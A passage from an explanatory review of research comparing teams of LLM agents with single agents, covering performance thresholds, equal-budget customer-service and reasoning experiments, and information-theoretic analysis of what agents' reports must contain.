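Discussion makes the answers worse when p is greater than a / (a + b). With a at 0.18 and b at 0.22, the threshold is 0.45. If agents recognised good arguments more reliably, a might be 0.3 and b might be 0.1, and discussion would help as long as fewer than 75 per cent of them were right. The threshold in this model depends on how agents respond to each other's messages, so it need not be 45 per cent.

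### How well the threshold predicts

Kim and colleagues tested the threshold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, with eight models on each. For each model, they compared a single agent with the best of four teams. The threshold correctly predicted whether the team would do better or worse than the single agent in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the single agent repaired 65 per cent of the faults and the best team repaired 70 per cent.

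Each of these scores rests on only 20 tasks, so one task is worth 5 percentage points and the margin of error is around 20 points either way. With scores this uncertain, the best of four teams can easily beat the single agent by luck. Comparing only the best team therefore weakens the evidence from the nine cases where the threshold predicted a gain, but strengthens the evidence from the seven where it predicted a loss, because in six of those even the best team did worse than the single agent.

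The centralised team's results show the same imbalance. The team did worse than the single agent in all seven cases where the single agent scored 45 per cent or more. In the nine cases where the single agent scored below 45 per cent, the team did better in five, equally well in two and worse in two. The evidence for keeping a strong single agent is therefore better than the evidence for replacing a weak one with a team.

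Luck affects the single agent's score too. Yang and Shi point out that a gain will tend to fall as the baseline rises because the gain is calculated from the baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5-nano repaired one fault out of 20 when it worked alone. If bad luck lowered that score, it also raised the apparent benefit of a team.

The threshold also doesn't account for the type of task. Single agents averaged between 31 and 35 per cent on Finance Agent, BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, averages low enough to favour a team on all three under the threshold. The centralised team gained 28 percentage points on Finance Agent, stayed level on BrowseComp-Plus and lost 6 points on Terminal-Bench. Whether agents can work on separate parts without waiting for each other seems at least as important as how well one agent does alone, but six benchmarks are too few to cleanly separate the two effects.

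The small number of benchmarks also weakens the statistical evidence. Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, so the 260 configurations provide much less evidence than 260 independent results would. Kim and colleagues allowed for this with a cluster-robust correction, which treats each benchmark as one group. The correction raised the p-value of the AB term, on which the threshold depends, from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance.

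The B term does remain significant after correction (p = 0.004). On its own, it shows only that configurations do better on tasks where the single agent also does well, not that adding agents stops helping. *PACE* warns that a 45 per cent threshold is hard to establish and shouldn't be taken as causal. Kim and colleagues now call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

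When fitted to some of the configurations and tested on the rest, the full equation accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the held-out scores (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). It was better at predicting which arrangement would be best, and did so correctly for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, though these came from benchmarks the equation already covered.

Results for newer models were harder to predict. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation ranked the hybrid team first for all three, but that team came first for none. The simpler threshold predicted the results better. GPT-5.2 scored 45 per cent alone and 48 per cent with its best team, while the two Gemini models improved more with theirs, from 36 to 50 per cent and from 34 to 48 per cent.

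All of these models date from 2025. Their successors probably score well above 45 per cent on many of the same tasks, so by the threshold a single agent would be the better choice on those tasks. But developers also give better models harder work, on which a single agent may again score low. This may reconcile the published title with the January blog post, in which Kim and Liu argued that "smarter models don't replace the need for multi-agent systems, they accelerate it".

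### Teams of more than four

Most teams in the study had three or four agents. In the first version, Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of turns T that n agents take:

T = 2.72 (n + 0.5)^1.724.

Going from three agents to six raises the number of turns, T, from about 24 to about 69. With a fixed budget, each turn would get roughly a third as many tokens, and Kim and colleagues concluded that agents in teams larger than three or four have too few tokens to reason with. The formula is based on averages from a narrow range of team sizes, so it is a weak guide to larger ones. In their own trials with up to nine agents, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

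The limit may also depend on how the agents communicate. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system whose performance kept improving as agents were added, up to 128. Its agents publish findings to a shared store and build on one another's work, citing the messages they use. No planner assigns tasks. The paper attributes the diminishing returns in earlier studies to designs that didn't limit how many messages each agent reads.

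ScaleMAS also works well when an agent fails, because no other agent is waiting for it. On BrowseComp-Plus, seven working agents scored 19.4 per cent both with and without an eighth that failed at every step. In a centralised team, a failed executor may leave part of the plan undone.

### Counting messages without reading them

Kim and colleagues measured how similar the agents' outputs were and how often agents wrote to each other, which was about 0.4 messages per turn in the centralised team. They did not measure whether a report contained the facts its reader needed. Two centralised teams could send the same number of messages and have the same overhead, even if the executors in one left out every hotel fee.

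The closest they came was an estimate of the information gained through coordination:

ΔI = ½ log (V_before / V_after).

V is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the team will complete the task. Kim and colleagues estimated p by sampling ten lines of reasoning before the agents exchanged messages and ten afterwards. On Finance Agent, the gain averaged 1.4 bits in successful runs and 0.4 in failed ones.

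But V measures only how uncertain the prediction is. Whether p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 or falls from 0.5 to 0.1, V falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and the gain is about 0.74 bits. In the hotel example, the misleading report would make the planner more confident that it had met the user's limit, and this misplaced confidence would count as information gained in ΔI.

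## A customer service team against one agent on an equal budget

Kim and colleagues counted the messages between agents but didn't check what resulted from them, and none of their six benchmarks involved a user. Yang and Shi addressed both gaps in a customer service experiment. Whenever the planner ordered a change to the company's records, they compared the order with what the executor then did. The executor carried out only about a quarter of these orders exactly as written, and the team scored an average of 28 percentage points lower than a single agent.

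The tasks come from τ²-bench, a collection of simulated support conversations. A language model plays the customer, who gives out facts a few at a time and sometimes asks for things the company's policy forbids. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent has tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the customer also has some tools. In one example, the customer calls about a broken phone and has to restart it or change its settings while the agent explains how. Success depends mainly on whether the company's database, or the customer's phone, ends up in the right state.

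### One request, eight model calls

The single agent in Yang and Shi's experiment is the standard one for τ²-bench. It reads the company's policy, talks to the customer and calls the tools itself. The team's three agents use the same model as the single agent. Only the planner talks to the customer, and only the database agent calls tools. The policy advisor answers each of the planner's questions from a fresh context and quotes the relevant lines of the policy.

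Suppose a customer asks an airline to cancel a booking. A single agent could do this in three calls to the model: one to look up the booking, one to cancel it and one to tell the customer. The team needs at least eight:

1. The planner reads the request and orders the database agent to find the booking.
2. The database agent calls the lookup tool.
3. The database agent reads the result and reports to the planner.
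4. The planner updates its plan and asks the advisor whether the policy allows a cancellation.
5. The advisor answers.
6. The planner orders the database agent to cancel the booking.
7. The database agent calls the cancellation tool.
8. The planner writes to the customer.

Without the question to the advisor, the team would make six calls, still twice as many as the single agent. None of them can run in parallel, because each depends on the one before. The customer also reveals information turn by turn, so the planner can't divide the work in advance as Anthropic's lead agent does.

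### A shared ledger for what the agents write

*PACE* separates the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation with an identity:

p_team − p_single = [p_team − f(B)] + [f(B) − p_single],

where p is a success rate and f(B) is the best rate that the same models could reach with the team's budget, B, if they never read each other's work. The second bracket is the value of the extra computation alone. For example, *PACE* reanalyses 14 comparisons by Choi and colleagues, in which a single attempt scored 67.0 per cent on average and a debate among five agents scored 71.5. A majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had debated anything, scored 74.7. The debate looked like a gain of 4.5 points, but it was about 3 points worse than a vote that used less computation.

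Voting doesn't suit customer service, because an agent can't cancel the same booking five times and take the most common result. Yang and Shi set a token budget for each whole conversation instead. They first ran the single agent without a limit on 50 tasks, three times each, for every combination of model and type of task, which they call a cell. If κⱼ is the number of tokens the model writes in call j, a conversation costs

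C = Σ κⱼ,

and the team's ceiling in that cell is

B = 4 × Q₀.₇₅(C),

where Q₀.₇₅(C) is the 75th percentile of the single agent's costs. Four was the smallest multiple that would have covered even the single agent's longest conversation. With Gemini 3 Flash on telecom tasks, the percentile was 8,954 tokens and the ceiling 35,816.

The team's three agents share one budget, which also covers their hidden reasoning and their messages to each other. When the budget runs low, the software tells the team to finish. When almost nothing is left, the software ends the conversation.

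The ledger leaves out the tokens the agents read. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, because each call includes the instructions, the policy and the conversation so far. If the ledger had counted both, writing would have made up less than 2 per cent of the total, and the team's budget would mostly have gone on rereading the same text. The ratio depends on the model. It was about 17 to 1 in a later run with a model that reasoned at greater length.

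The team was still more expensive when input tokens were counted. Its cost in dollars, which also includes the simulated customer, was 1.4 to 3.1 times the single agent's. In a typical conversation, the team wrote 2.8 to 6.1 times as many tokens as the single agent, depending on the cell. "Equal budget" here means that both had the same limit, which the single agent rarely needed to reach. By the rule in *PACE*, a single agent winning with less computation is good evidence against a gain from teamwork.

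### Worse in twelve of thirteen cells

Yang and Shi ran 16 cells in their main experiment. In 13 of them, the team passed basic checks of whether it was working, such as never sending computer code to a customer. The table gives the percentage of successful conversations, with the single agent first and the team second:

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 42.7 → 45.3 | 68.0 → 44.7 | 32.7 → 19.3 |
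| GPT-5-mini | 74.7 → 58.0 | 76.0 → 48.0 | 77.3 → 66.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7 → 62.7 | 77.3 → 41.3 | 34.0 → 12.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 → 55.3 | 80.0 → 25.3 | 91.3 → 10.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | – | – | 94.7 → 23.3 |

The team did worse in 12 cells and tied in one, GPT-5-nano on airline tasks. The average loss, weighted by the precision of each result, was 28 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 44. This average excludes the Qwen cell, which lacked other results the analysis needed. The 45 per cent threshold from Google and MIT's study correctly predicted a loss in all ten cells clearly above it but wrongly predicted gains in the two clearly below.

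Running out of budget accounts for much of the loss. The software cut off about 800 of the team's 1,950 conversations for this reason, and these contributed 74 per cent of the average loss. With Gemini 3 Flash on telecom tasks, 68 per cent of conversations ran out of budget, and none of those succeeded.

To see whether the budget ceiling was hiding a benefit, Yang and Shi removed it for the three combinations of model and task where the single agent was weakest. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on telecom tasks, the team then caught up, using 5.5 times the single agent's median tokens. With GPT-5-nano, the team still tied on airline tasks and still lost by 10 points on telecom tasks. Yang and Shi did not remove the ceiling for the combinations with the largest losses, so we don't know how much the team would have improved there. Only a third of the telecom conversations that Gemini 3 Flash's team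 finished were successful, which suggests that the budget was not its only problem.

The policy advisor should have helped prevent changes that broke the rules. The single agent changed a record it should have left alone in 55 conversations and the team did so in 43, a difference that could be due to chance. Failures to make a required change rose from 126 with the single agent to 268 with the team. One reason may be that some planners seldom asked for advice. The two GPT-5 models consulted the advisor in at most 21 of the 150 conversations in any cell, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in nearly all.

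### Orders for tools that did not exist

The planner never saw the descriptions of the tools. Only the database agent had them, so the planner had to guess what each tool was called and what details it required. Yang and Shi traced 2,744 orders to change a record:

| What the database agent did | Share of orders |
|---|---|
| Carried out the order exactly as written | 25% |
| Replaced a tool name that did not exist with the right one | 13% |
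| Corrected the names of the details the tool required | 19% |
| Refused the order or did something else, and reported back | 41% |
| Carried out the order with a changed value | 1.5% |

The orders that the database agent corrected probably did little harm. If the planner asks for "cancel_flight" and the tool is called "cancel_booking", a capable executor can work out what the planner means. Changed values are more dangerous, because a wrong date or amount may enter the database unnoticed, but they were rare. The figure of three-quarters therefore greatly overstates how often the team did something the planner hadn't intended.

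The 41 per cent that came back may have done more damage, because each one requires a report and another plan, and both count against the team's budget. Yang and Shi did not measure how much of the budget this used. Across the 13 cells, however, there is almost no relationship between the share of orders carried out as written and the size of the loss. Gemini 3 Flash on airline tasks had one of the highest shares, 41 per cent, and lost 25 points, while GPT-5-nano had 16 per cent on the same tasks and tied.

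Information can also degrade on its way back to the customer. LangChain's *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* compares teams on a modified version of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In one team, only a supervisor could reply to the user, so it had to pass on what its subagents had found. This team scored slightly lower than one without such a supervisor. LangChain attributes the difference to the supervisor's "translation".

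### A flaw in the design or in this version of it?

Yang and Shi committed in advance to fix the team and rerun the experiment if the database agent carried out fewer than 90 per cent of orders exactly as written. No cell exceeded 41 per cent. They wrote a fix that shows the planner the tool descriptions without letting it call the tools, and tried it on 15 conversations. The database agent then carried out 13 of 18 orders as written, or 72 per cent. They did not rerun the main experiment with the fix, which they disclose as a deviation from their plan.

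The trial was small, but it suggests that most of the mismatched orders came from the missing descriptions, an easily avoided flaw in this version. The trial did not measure whether the fix made more conversations succeed, so it might have reduced the 28-point loss a lot or hardly at all. Two of the five remaining mismatches occurred because the database agent refused on policy grounds, and more information about the tools would not settle that disagreement between the agents about the rules.

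Yang and Shi also tested a single agent that followed the team's cycle of planning and review. On each turn it made one call to update its plan, check the policy and draft the next action, then a second call to review the draft and act. It had the same token ceiling as the team. The table compares it with the others in the three cells where the standard agent was weakest:

| | Standard agent | One agent that plans and reviews | Team | Team without a ceiling |
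|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5-nano, telecom | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 44.0% |

On telecom tasks, the planning agent beat the team by 24 points with one model and by 8 with the other. Its scores were not clearly different from the standard agent's in any of the three cells, so the extra planning and review can't explain the team's losses on telecom tasks. The cause must be the division of the work or the team planner's lack of access to the tool descriptions, which the planning agent could see, but the comparison doesn't separate the two.

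Tool descriptions did not prevent every mistake. In the Gemini cell, the planning agent replaced the tool it had drafted in 419 of 1,807 turns, and Yang and Shi note that it drafted names of tools that didn't exist. It could correct the mistake in the review call it was making anyway. In the team, a refused order goes back to the planner and starts another round. These extra rounds result from the team's design, though a better-informed planner would cause fewer of them.

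One result favours the team. GPT-5.2 played the customer in the main experiment, but Yang and Shi repeated three of the airline comparisons with GPT-4.1, the benchmark's default. When the agents ran on GPT-5-nano, the single agent's score fell to 37.3 per cent and the team's rose to 47.3 per cent, a lead of 10 points with an interval from 1 to 19. This is weak evidence for the team, because the change between customers could be due to chance and the other two comparisons hardly changed. It shows that the choice of simulated customer can decide a close comparison. Real customers may be less cooperative than either model.

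The most likely explanation is that a fault in this version made an expensive design worse. The setting also put teams at a disadvantage, because their agents had nothing to do in parallel and the single agent had only one company's tools to choose from. In LangChain's test, a single agent's score fell sharply once it also had the instructions and tools for two or more unrelated domains. That test didn't control for computation, but a company with dozens of departments might have more reason to divide the work among agents.

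### Multi-hop questions with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela's equal-budget comparison had no customer and no tools, so the agents only had to reason about multi-hop questions (which require several linked facts) and pass messages. The pair's argument from the data-processing inequality favours the single agent only if that agent makes perfect use of its context.

They compared the single agent with five kinds of team at budgets from 100 to 10,000 reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered an average of 41.8 per cent of questions correctly across four models and two sets of questions, while the teams averaged between 33.3 and 38.8 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, three of the teams scored almost as well as the single agent, at 42.0 to 42.3 per cent against 42.6. In those teams, several agents worked on the whole question by debating it, taking different roles or answering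 separately. The two teams in which a planner divided the question into steps or subtasks still scored lower, at 38.7 and 39.9 per cent.

The teams that caught up also used more of their budget. On one set of questions, with Qwen3-30B and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single agent stopped after an average of 1,307 tokens, while the team with different roles used 4,850.

Tran and Kiela examined where the planner's sequential team went wrong, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on the harder questions. In 124 cases, only the single agent was right. In 23 of these, the team had written the correct answer in its reasoning but lost it before the final reply. The single agent made the same kind of mistake in 9 of the 72 cases where only the team was right, so an answer can be lost without a handoff.

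The single agent's advantage is modest. *PACE* reports that the teams in this study scored 0.7 points lower on average, but that average includes the 100-token budget, where the teams scored higher. The comparison at that budget was not really equal, because Google's software treats a limit on Gemini's reasoning only as a guide. On one set of questions with 100 tokens requested, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported token use was 84 as a single agent and 281 as the sequential team. Across the five larger budgets, the sequential team scored an average of 3.3 points lower than the single agent. With a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, and no token limit, the two scored almost the same on the harder questions, with 49.1 per cent for the single agent and 48.9 for the team.

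Tran and Kiela then tested what happens when the single agent can't make full use of its context. Their theory predicts that its lead will shrink as the damage increases, and that a team may overtake it. They let Qwen3-30B reason for up to 1,000 tokens, damaged the text of that reasoning, and had the model answer from what was left:

| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
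| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% of tokens replaced at random | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The team outscored the single agent only when most of the reasoning was masked or replaced with nonsense, mainly because the single agent's score fell while the team's barely changed. The team's score may have held steady because only the agents' reasoning was damaged. The messages between its workers presumably stayed readable, so each worker began with an intact account of the earlier steps.

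This supports the prediction, but random words in a model's reasoning are not much like the clutter in a real agent's record. The irrelevant sentences are a closer match, and the single agent kept its lead with those. Thirty sentences is also far less text than the search records in which Xia and colleagues saw agents give up, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a team would help there.

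### Teams designed by software and a team built by hand

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that design or assemble a team automatically with one model that answers five times and takes a majority vote. The vote usually did as well or better for much less money. With GPT-5 on web research questions, for example, the vote scored 83.9 per cent for $67, while MAS-Zero, one of the automatic systems, scored 71.6 per cent for $1,370. Half of the final designs from another system, AFlow, just gave the model the same prompt three times and combined the answers.

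Hard mathematics was the main exception. With GPT-5, a system called MAS-Orchestra scored 37.6 per cent for $147, while the vote scored 33.9 per cent for $116. In general, the comparison is slightly biased towards the vote, because Jwalapuram and colleagues report its best score across several sets of runs.

They then built a team by hand for a task that suits teamwork. Each question contains tables of share prices and a list of several investors' trades, and the team must work out which investor could have reached a profit target first or last. One agent turns the question into a structured list of names and targets. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant prices and a third does the calculations using only those prices. An ordinary program passes the work between the agents, processes the investors in parallel and compares the results.

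With GPT-5, this team reached 96.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.0 per cent for the vote, and total cost rose only from $478 to $555. With GPT-4o, accuracy hardly differed (22.1 and 22.6 per cent) because the model still made too many mistakes finding prices and calculating.

The gain with GPT-5 is far larger than the extra spending could plausibly explain. The team's designers decided in advance what each agent would receive, and no planner had to guess the name of a tool. But the designers also knew what kind of question was coming, and their program made the final comparison without a language model. Jwalapuram and colleagues did not give the single agent the same program, so some of the gain may come from the program.

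## What a specialist's report must contain

The share-price team did well partly because its designers had worked out in advance what information each agent needed. On an unfamiliar task nobody has done this, so each specialist (an executor with evidence the other agents lack) has to decide what to report. Two research groups have studied that decision using tasks small enough to calculate exactly what a message must contain.

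### Two accurate reports that carry no information

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) opens with an example about a delivery. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each type is equally likely to be ordered and equally likely to arrive, and the order has no influence on the delivery. Whichever type the customer ordered, there is a 50 per cent chance that the other type arrived, so the first agent reports a 50 per cent chance of a match. The second agent reports 50 per cent for the same reason.

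Both reports are correct but uninformative, because the agents would have sent the same numbers whichever connectors they had seen. If each agent had named its connector instead, a planner could have answered with certainty.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, illustrate the same problem with coins. Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and estimate the chance that the two results differ. Each announces 50 per cent, so they agree at once, although their two results together would give the answer. If Alice and Bob were specialists, a planner that took their agreement as a sign that the question was settled would miss that answer.

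Chu and Shen distinguish three requirements for a useful message. The format must be able to carry the information the decision needs (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant evidence (selection), and the reader must use it correctly (utilisation). The connector reports fail on sufficiency, so better agents would not help.

### Reporting loss

To measure how much a format loses, Chu and Shen use log loss, which is −log q, where q is the probability that a prediction gave to what actually happened. Let Y be the outcome, such as whether the connectors match. Let U be all the agents' private evidence, S what every agent already knows, and P the probabilities they report. For a reader who has S and some further information Z, the lowest achievable average log loss is the conditional entropy H(Y | S, Z). The reporting loss is the gap between the best a reader can do with the reports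 and the best it can do with the evidence:

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U).

The agents work out P from S and U, so a reader who has S and U gains nothing from P. That makes H(Y | S, U) equal to H(Y | S, P, U), and the gap becomes

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, P, U) = I(Y; U | S, P).

This is a conditional mutual information, the amount that the evidence would still add for a reader who already has the reports.

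In the connector example, both reports are always 50 per cent. The two answers remain equally likely after the planner has read them, so H(Y | S, P) is log 2. The connector types determine the answer, so H(Y | S, U) is zero. The reporting loss is therefore log 2 (one bit, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms), which is all the information the connector types gave about the answer.

Chu and Shen then tested a fuller version with language models. Each order and each product specified a connector, a capacity and an operating temperature. The connector had to match, and the product's other two ratings had to meet the order's requirements. When two agents reported only the probability of a match and software combined their reports, the result was right for 44 of 60 pairs. A language model given the specifications themselves was right for all 60. The scores were the same with all three models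 tested, two sizes of Qwen3.5 and Google's small Gemma 4.

Even the figure of 44 overstates how well the probability reports worked, because 46 of the 64 possible pairs of order and product are incompatible. A planner that always answered "incompatible" would have done about as well.

The formula also predicted the size of the penalty for sending probabilities. In nine variations of another task, with reporting losses from zero to log 2, the measured penalty was within 0.02 of Δ for the larger Qwen model. The smaller model's penalty differed from Δ by much more, because that model made mistakes both in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

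### When probabilities are enough

Probabilities can work well for other kinds of evidence. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, three agents each have a private sensor reading that is right 70 per cent of the time, and all three see the same inspection of the machine. Suppose the inspection is right 75 per cent of the time and indicates a fault. The inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1 for a fault. Two sensors indicate a fault and one doesn't, so the agents report probabilities of 87.5, 87.5 and 56.25 per cent, or odds of 7, 7 and 9/7 to 1.

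Multiplying these odds counts the shared inspection three times, so the planner has to divide by its odds twice:

(7 × 7 × 9/7) / 3² = 7.

The combined odds are 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5 per cent, which is what someone with all four readings would calculate. Averaging the three reports would give 77 per cent, and multiplying without the correction would give over 98 per cent. With the correction, both Qwen models' reports led to the right probability for all 32 patterns of readings.

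The correction works because the sensors are conditionally independent. Once we know whether the machine is faulty, one sensor's reading doesn't help us predict another's. The connectors, by contrast, are unrelated until we know whether they match, and then we can infer either one from the other. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if evidence is conditionally independent, ideal reasoners who exchange probabilities until they agree have also pooled all their relevant information.

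This suggests that a planner's brief should ask specialists for their actual findings if one specialist's finding could change what another's means for the decision. For example, the importance of a hotel's advertised price depends on whether the hotel also charges a fee.

Agents that report probabilities can sometimes reach the right estimate over several rounds of messages, even when their evidence interacts. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) analyses a chain of clues that Alice and Bob can interpret only together. In one case, the clues move the chance of "yes" from 50 per cent up by 20 points, then down by 15 and by another 10, so the right final estimate is 45 per cent. Alice knows the direction of the first clue and reports 70 per cent. Bob works out that clue from her number, combines it with his own evidence and reports 55. Alice does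 the same with his number and reaches 45.

If they had exchanged only "yes" or "no", both would have kept answering "yes". With these three step sizes, such an exchange ends with the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Exchanging probabilities works here because each possible history of clues produces a different probability. With the connectors, the probability stays at 50 per cent, so further rounds would not help.

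### Why it helps to ask first

A format that can carry the right fact helps little if the sender doesn't know which fact the planner needs. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent knows an error code and another has a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each of K codes. The planner needs the entry for one code.

If the agent with the manual has to report before it knows the code, it must in effect send the whole manual. There are 2ᴷ possible manuals. Any two differ on at least one code, so if both produced the same message, the reader would get that code wrong for one of them. Every manual therefore needs its own message, which takes K bits. Allowing occasional errors lowers the number of bits, but it still grows in proportion to K.

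If the other agent first sends the code, the code takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the reply takes one more. For 64 entries the total is 7 bits instead of 64, and for 1,024 entries it is 11 instead of 1,024.

Chu and Shen tested manuals of 16 and 64 entries and allowed 64 tokens of messages. Software that sent as many entries as would fit could send seven, which included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. The reader answered 74 correctly, but was guessing when the right entry was missing. When the agent with the code asked first, both Qwen models answered all 100 correctly. The two methods did equally well in a control where the agent with the manual already knew the code, so the advantage came from asking.

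The advantage of asking over reporting everything at once also depended on the wordy format, which gave each entry its own label. When software packed four entries into one character, a 64-entry manual and the code fitted into about 30 tokens, and reporting everything at once worked as well as asking.

In a planner–executor system, the brief contains the planner's request to the executor, so it mattered that the hotel brief left out the user's $150 limit.

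Asking a question doesn't help if the question never arrives. Gemma left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, usually by sending an empty message, and scored slightly lower with asking (35 of 50) than without it (37). The smaller Qwen model sometimes did this too when message limits were larger. This led to 18 errors, and in 17 of them the reader gave a wrong answer with complete certainty, although it had never received the code.

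### Facts that matter only in combination

Selection is harder in ordinary language, where the facts don't come in a numbered list. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks in which the facts known to every agent point to a wrong choice. In one, four agents must decide whether to send people in an emergency to a hill, a town beyond a tunnel or a city across a bridge. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill, so the town and the city look better. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. No single fact rules out a destination, but together they rule out the town and the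 city, leaving the hill.

Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents given all the facts. To find the cause, Li and colleagues took 18 of the tasks and made every agent share everything it knew in its first message. This raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them.

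Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round raised GPT-4.1's score to only 24.1 per cent, presumably because a summariser cannot include what nobody has mentioned. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash more, raising its score from 17.3 to 71.3 per cent. GPT-4.1 did better, scoring 80 per cent, when each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the current favourite might be wrong, even though the agents did not share everything they knew.

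Agents can practically disclose everything when each has only a handful of facts, but an executor with 50,000 tokens of web pages would fill the planner's context by doing so. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at noticing when other agents lack information they have.

### A complete message the reader could not use

Utilisation fails when the reader receives all the necessary information and still gets the answer wrong. Chu and Shen packed a manual of 1,024 entries into fewer than 256 tokens and sent it with the error code to the larger Qwen model. Given the same message, the model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly with 4,096 tokens of reasoning and all 25 with 32,768.

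Asking first also gave 25 out of 25 with the smaller reasoning allowance, because the reader received one entry instead of a dense block of characters. However, asking took three calls to the model, and the agent with the manual had to read it in the wordy format. Although the reader received only a short message, asking used about 42,600 tokens per case in total, against 5,100 for sending the packed manual.

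Shi and colleagues found a more severe case in a maze task where each of two agents sees half of the map. When agents passed on their full responses, including their reasoning, they solved almost no mazes. GPT-5.4-nano, one of the two models tested, solved more than 85 per cent when it had the complete map. Sending more text evidently does not make up for failing to send the evidence in a usable form.

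### No team beats a central decision-maker with the same information

Better messages can reduce these losses, but only up to a limit. The March version of *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that no network of agents can have a lower expected loss than an ideal central decision-maker with the same information. Anchan and Sen review this theorem.

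The proof covers teams whose specialists use different tools and send messages in any pattern without loops. Like Tran and Kiela's argument about a single record, it relies on the fact that a central decision-maker could simulate the whole team, but it also allows evidence to enter at several points.

Replacing evidence E with a message M raises the expected log loss in predicting Y by I(Y; E | M). This has the same form as Chu and Shen's reporting loss, but M can be any message, including a prose summary. Nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate this increase for an ordinary report.

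Ao and colleagues illustrate the loss with 200 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7 per cent correctly when it saw the question. Accuracy was 43.5 per cent in a chain of three agents where only the first saw it. On 50 of the questions, chains scored 58.1 per cent when the agents passed on prose and 75.2 per cent when they passed on a probability for each answer.

This last comparison doesn't show that probabilities are the better format. The first agent in the prose chain was told not to answer the question, while the first agent in the other chain effectively answered it by giving the probabilities. That agent also had all the evidence, so there was no second connector for its report to leave out.

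### Twelve appointments and capacity for eleven

The October version is about which short reports work best when the planner can go back to the specialists' records but incurs a penalty for doing so. In its example, a planner has twelve appointments but shared capacity for only eleven. The twelfth needs an opening that one of the specialists may have, and the planner has to identify the exact opening.

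In the simplest case, each specialist can send only one of two messages. In a location report, the specialist says whether its most likely opening is available. If it isn't, the specialist may have a different opening or none. In a status report, the specialist says whether it has any opening, but not which. Ao and colleagues prove that if the specialists' openings are independent, the best report for each specialist is always one of these two kinds.

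Suppose there are n specialists and h of them send status reports. Let p be the chance that a specialist has nothing, and t the chance that a location report names nothing. The expected number of records the planner has to open is

(1 − pʰ) tⁿ⁻ʰ + pʰ tⁿ⁻ʰ [1 + p/t + … + (p/t)ⁿ⁻ʰ⁻¹],

with the bracket equal to zero if everyone sends a status report. The first term covers cases where no report names an opening but at least one status report is positive, so the planner opens that specialist's record. The second covers cases where every status report is negative and the planner has to search the other records one by one.

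In one of the distributions that Ao and colleagues use in their experiments, a specialist has nothing with probability 0.4 and its most likely opening with probability 0.3, so t is 0.7. With four specialists, the formula gives:

| Specialists sending status reports | Expected records opened |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.97 |

The best choice is to have three specialists try to name an opening while the fourth reports whether it has one. The gain over four location reports is small here, but it can be large when openings are rare and varied. Suppose there are 100 specialists, each with a 10 per cent chance of having an opening, and each opening is equally likely to be any of 100 kinds. Location reports let the planner place the appointment immediately about 9.5 per cent of the time, while status reports never do. But the planner has to open about nine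 records on average with location reports, compared with at most one with status reports.

If the planner can check a specialist's reports, a developer who judged them by how often the planner could act on them immediately would choose the wrong kind of report.

### Identical and crossed reports

The value of a report also depends on what the other specialists send. In another of Ao and colleagues' examples, two specialists each hold one of nine labels, and the planner has to find out whether they hold the same one. Each can send one of three messages. Afterwards, the planner can check whether a specialist holds a particular label. It helps to picture the labels in a grid:

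| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

With identical reports, both specialists give the row. If both report the top row, the label they share could be 1, 2 or 3. The planner may need three checks, asking the first specialist about 1 and then 2 to learn that the label is 3, and then asking the second specialist about 3.

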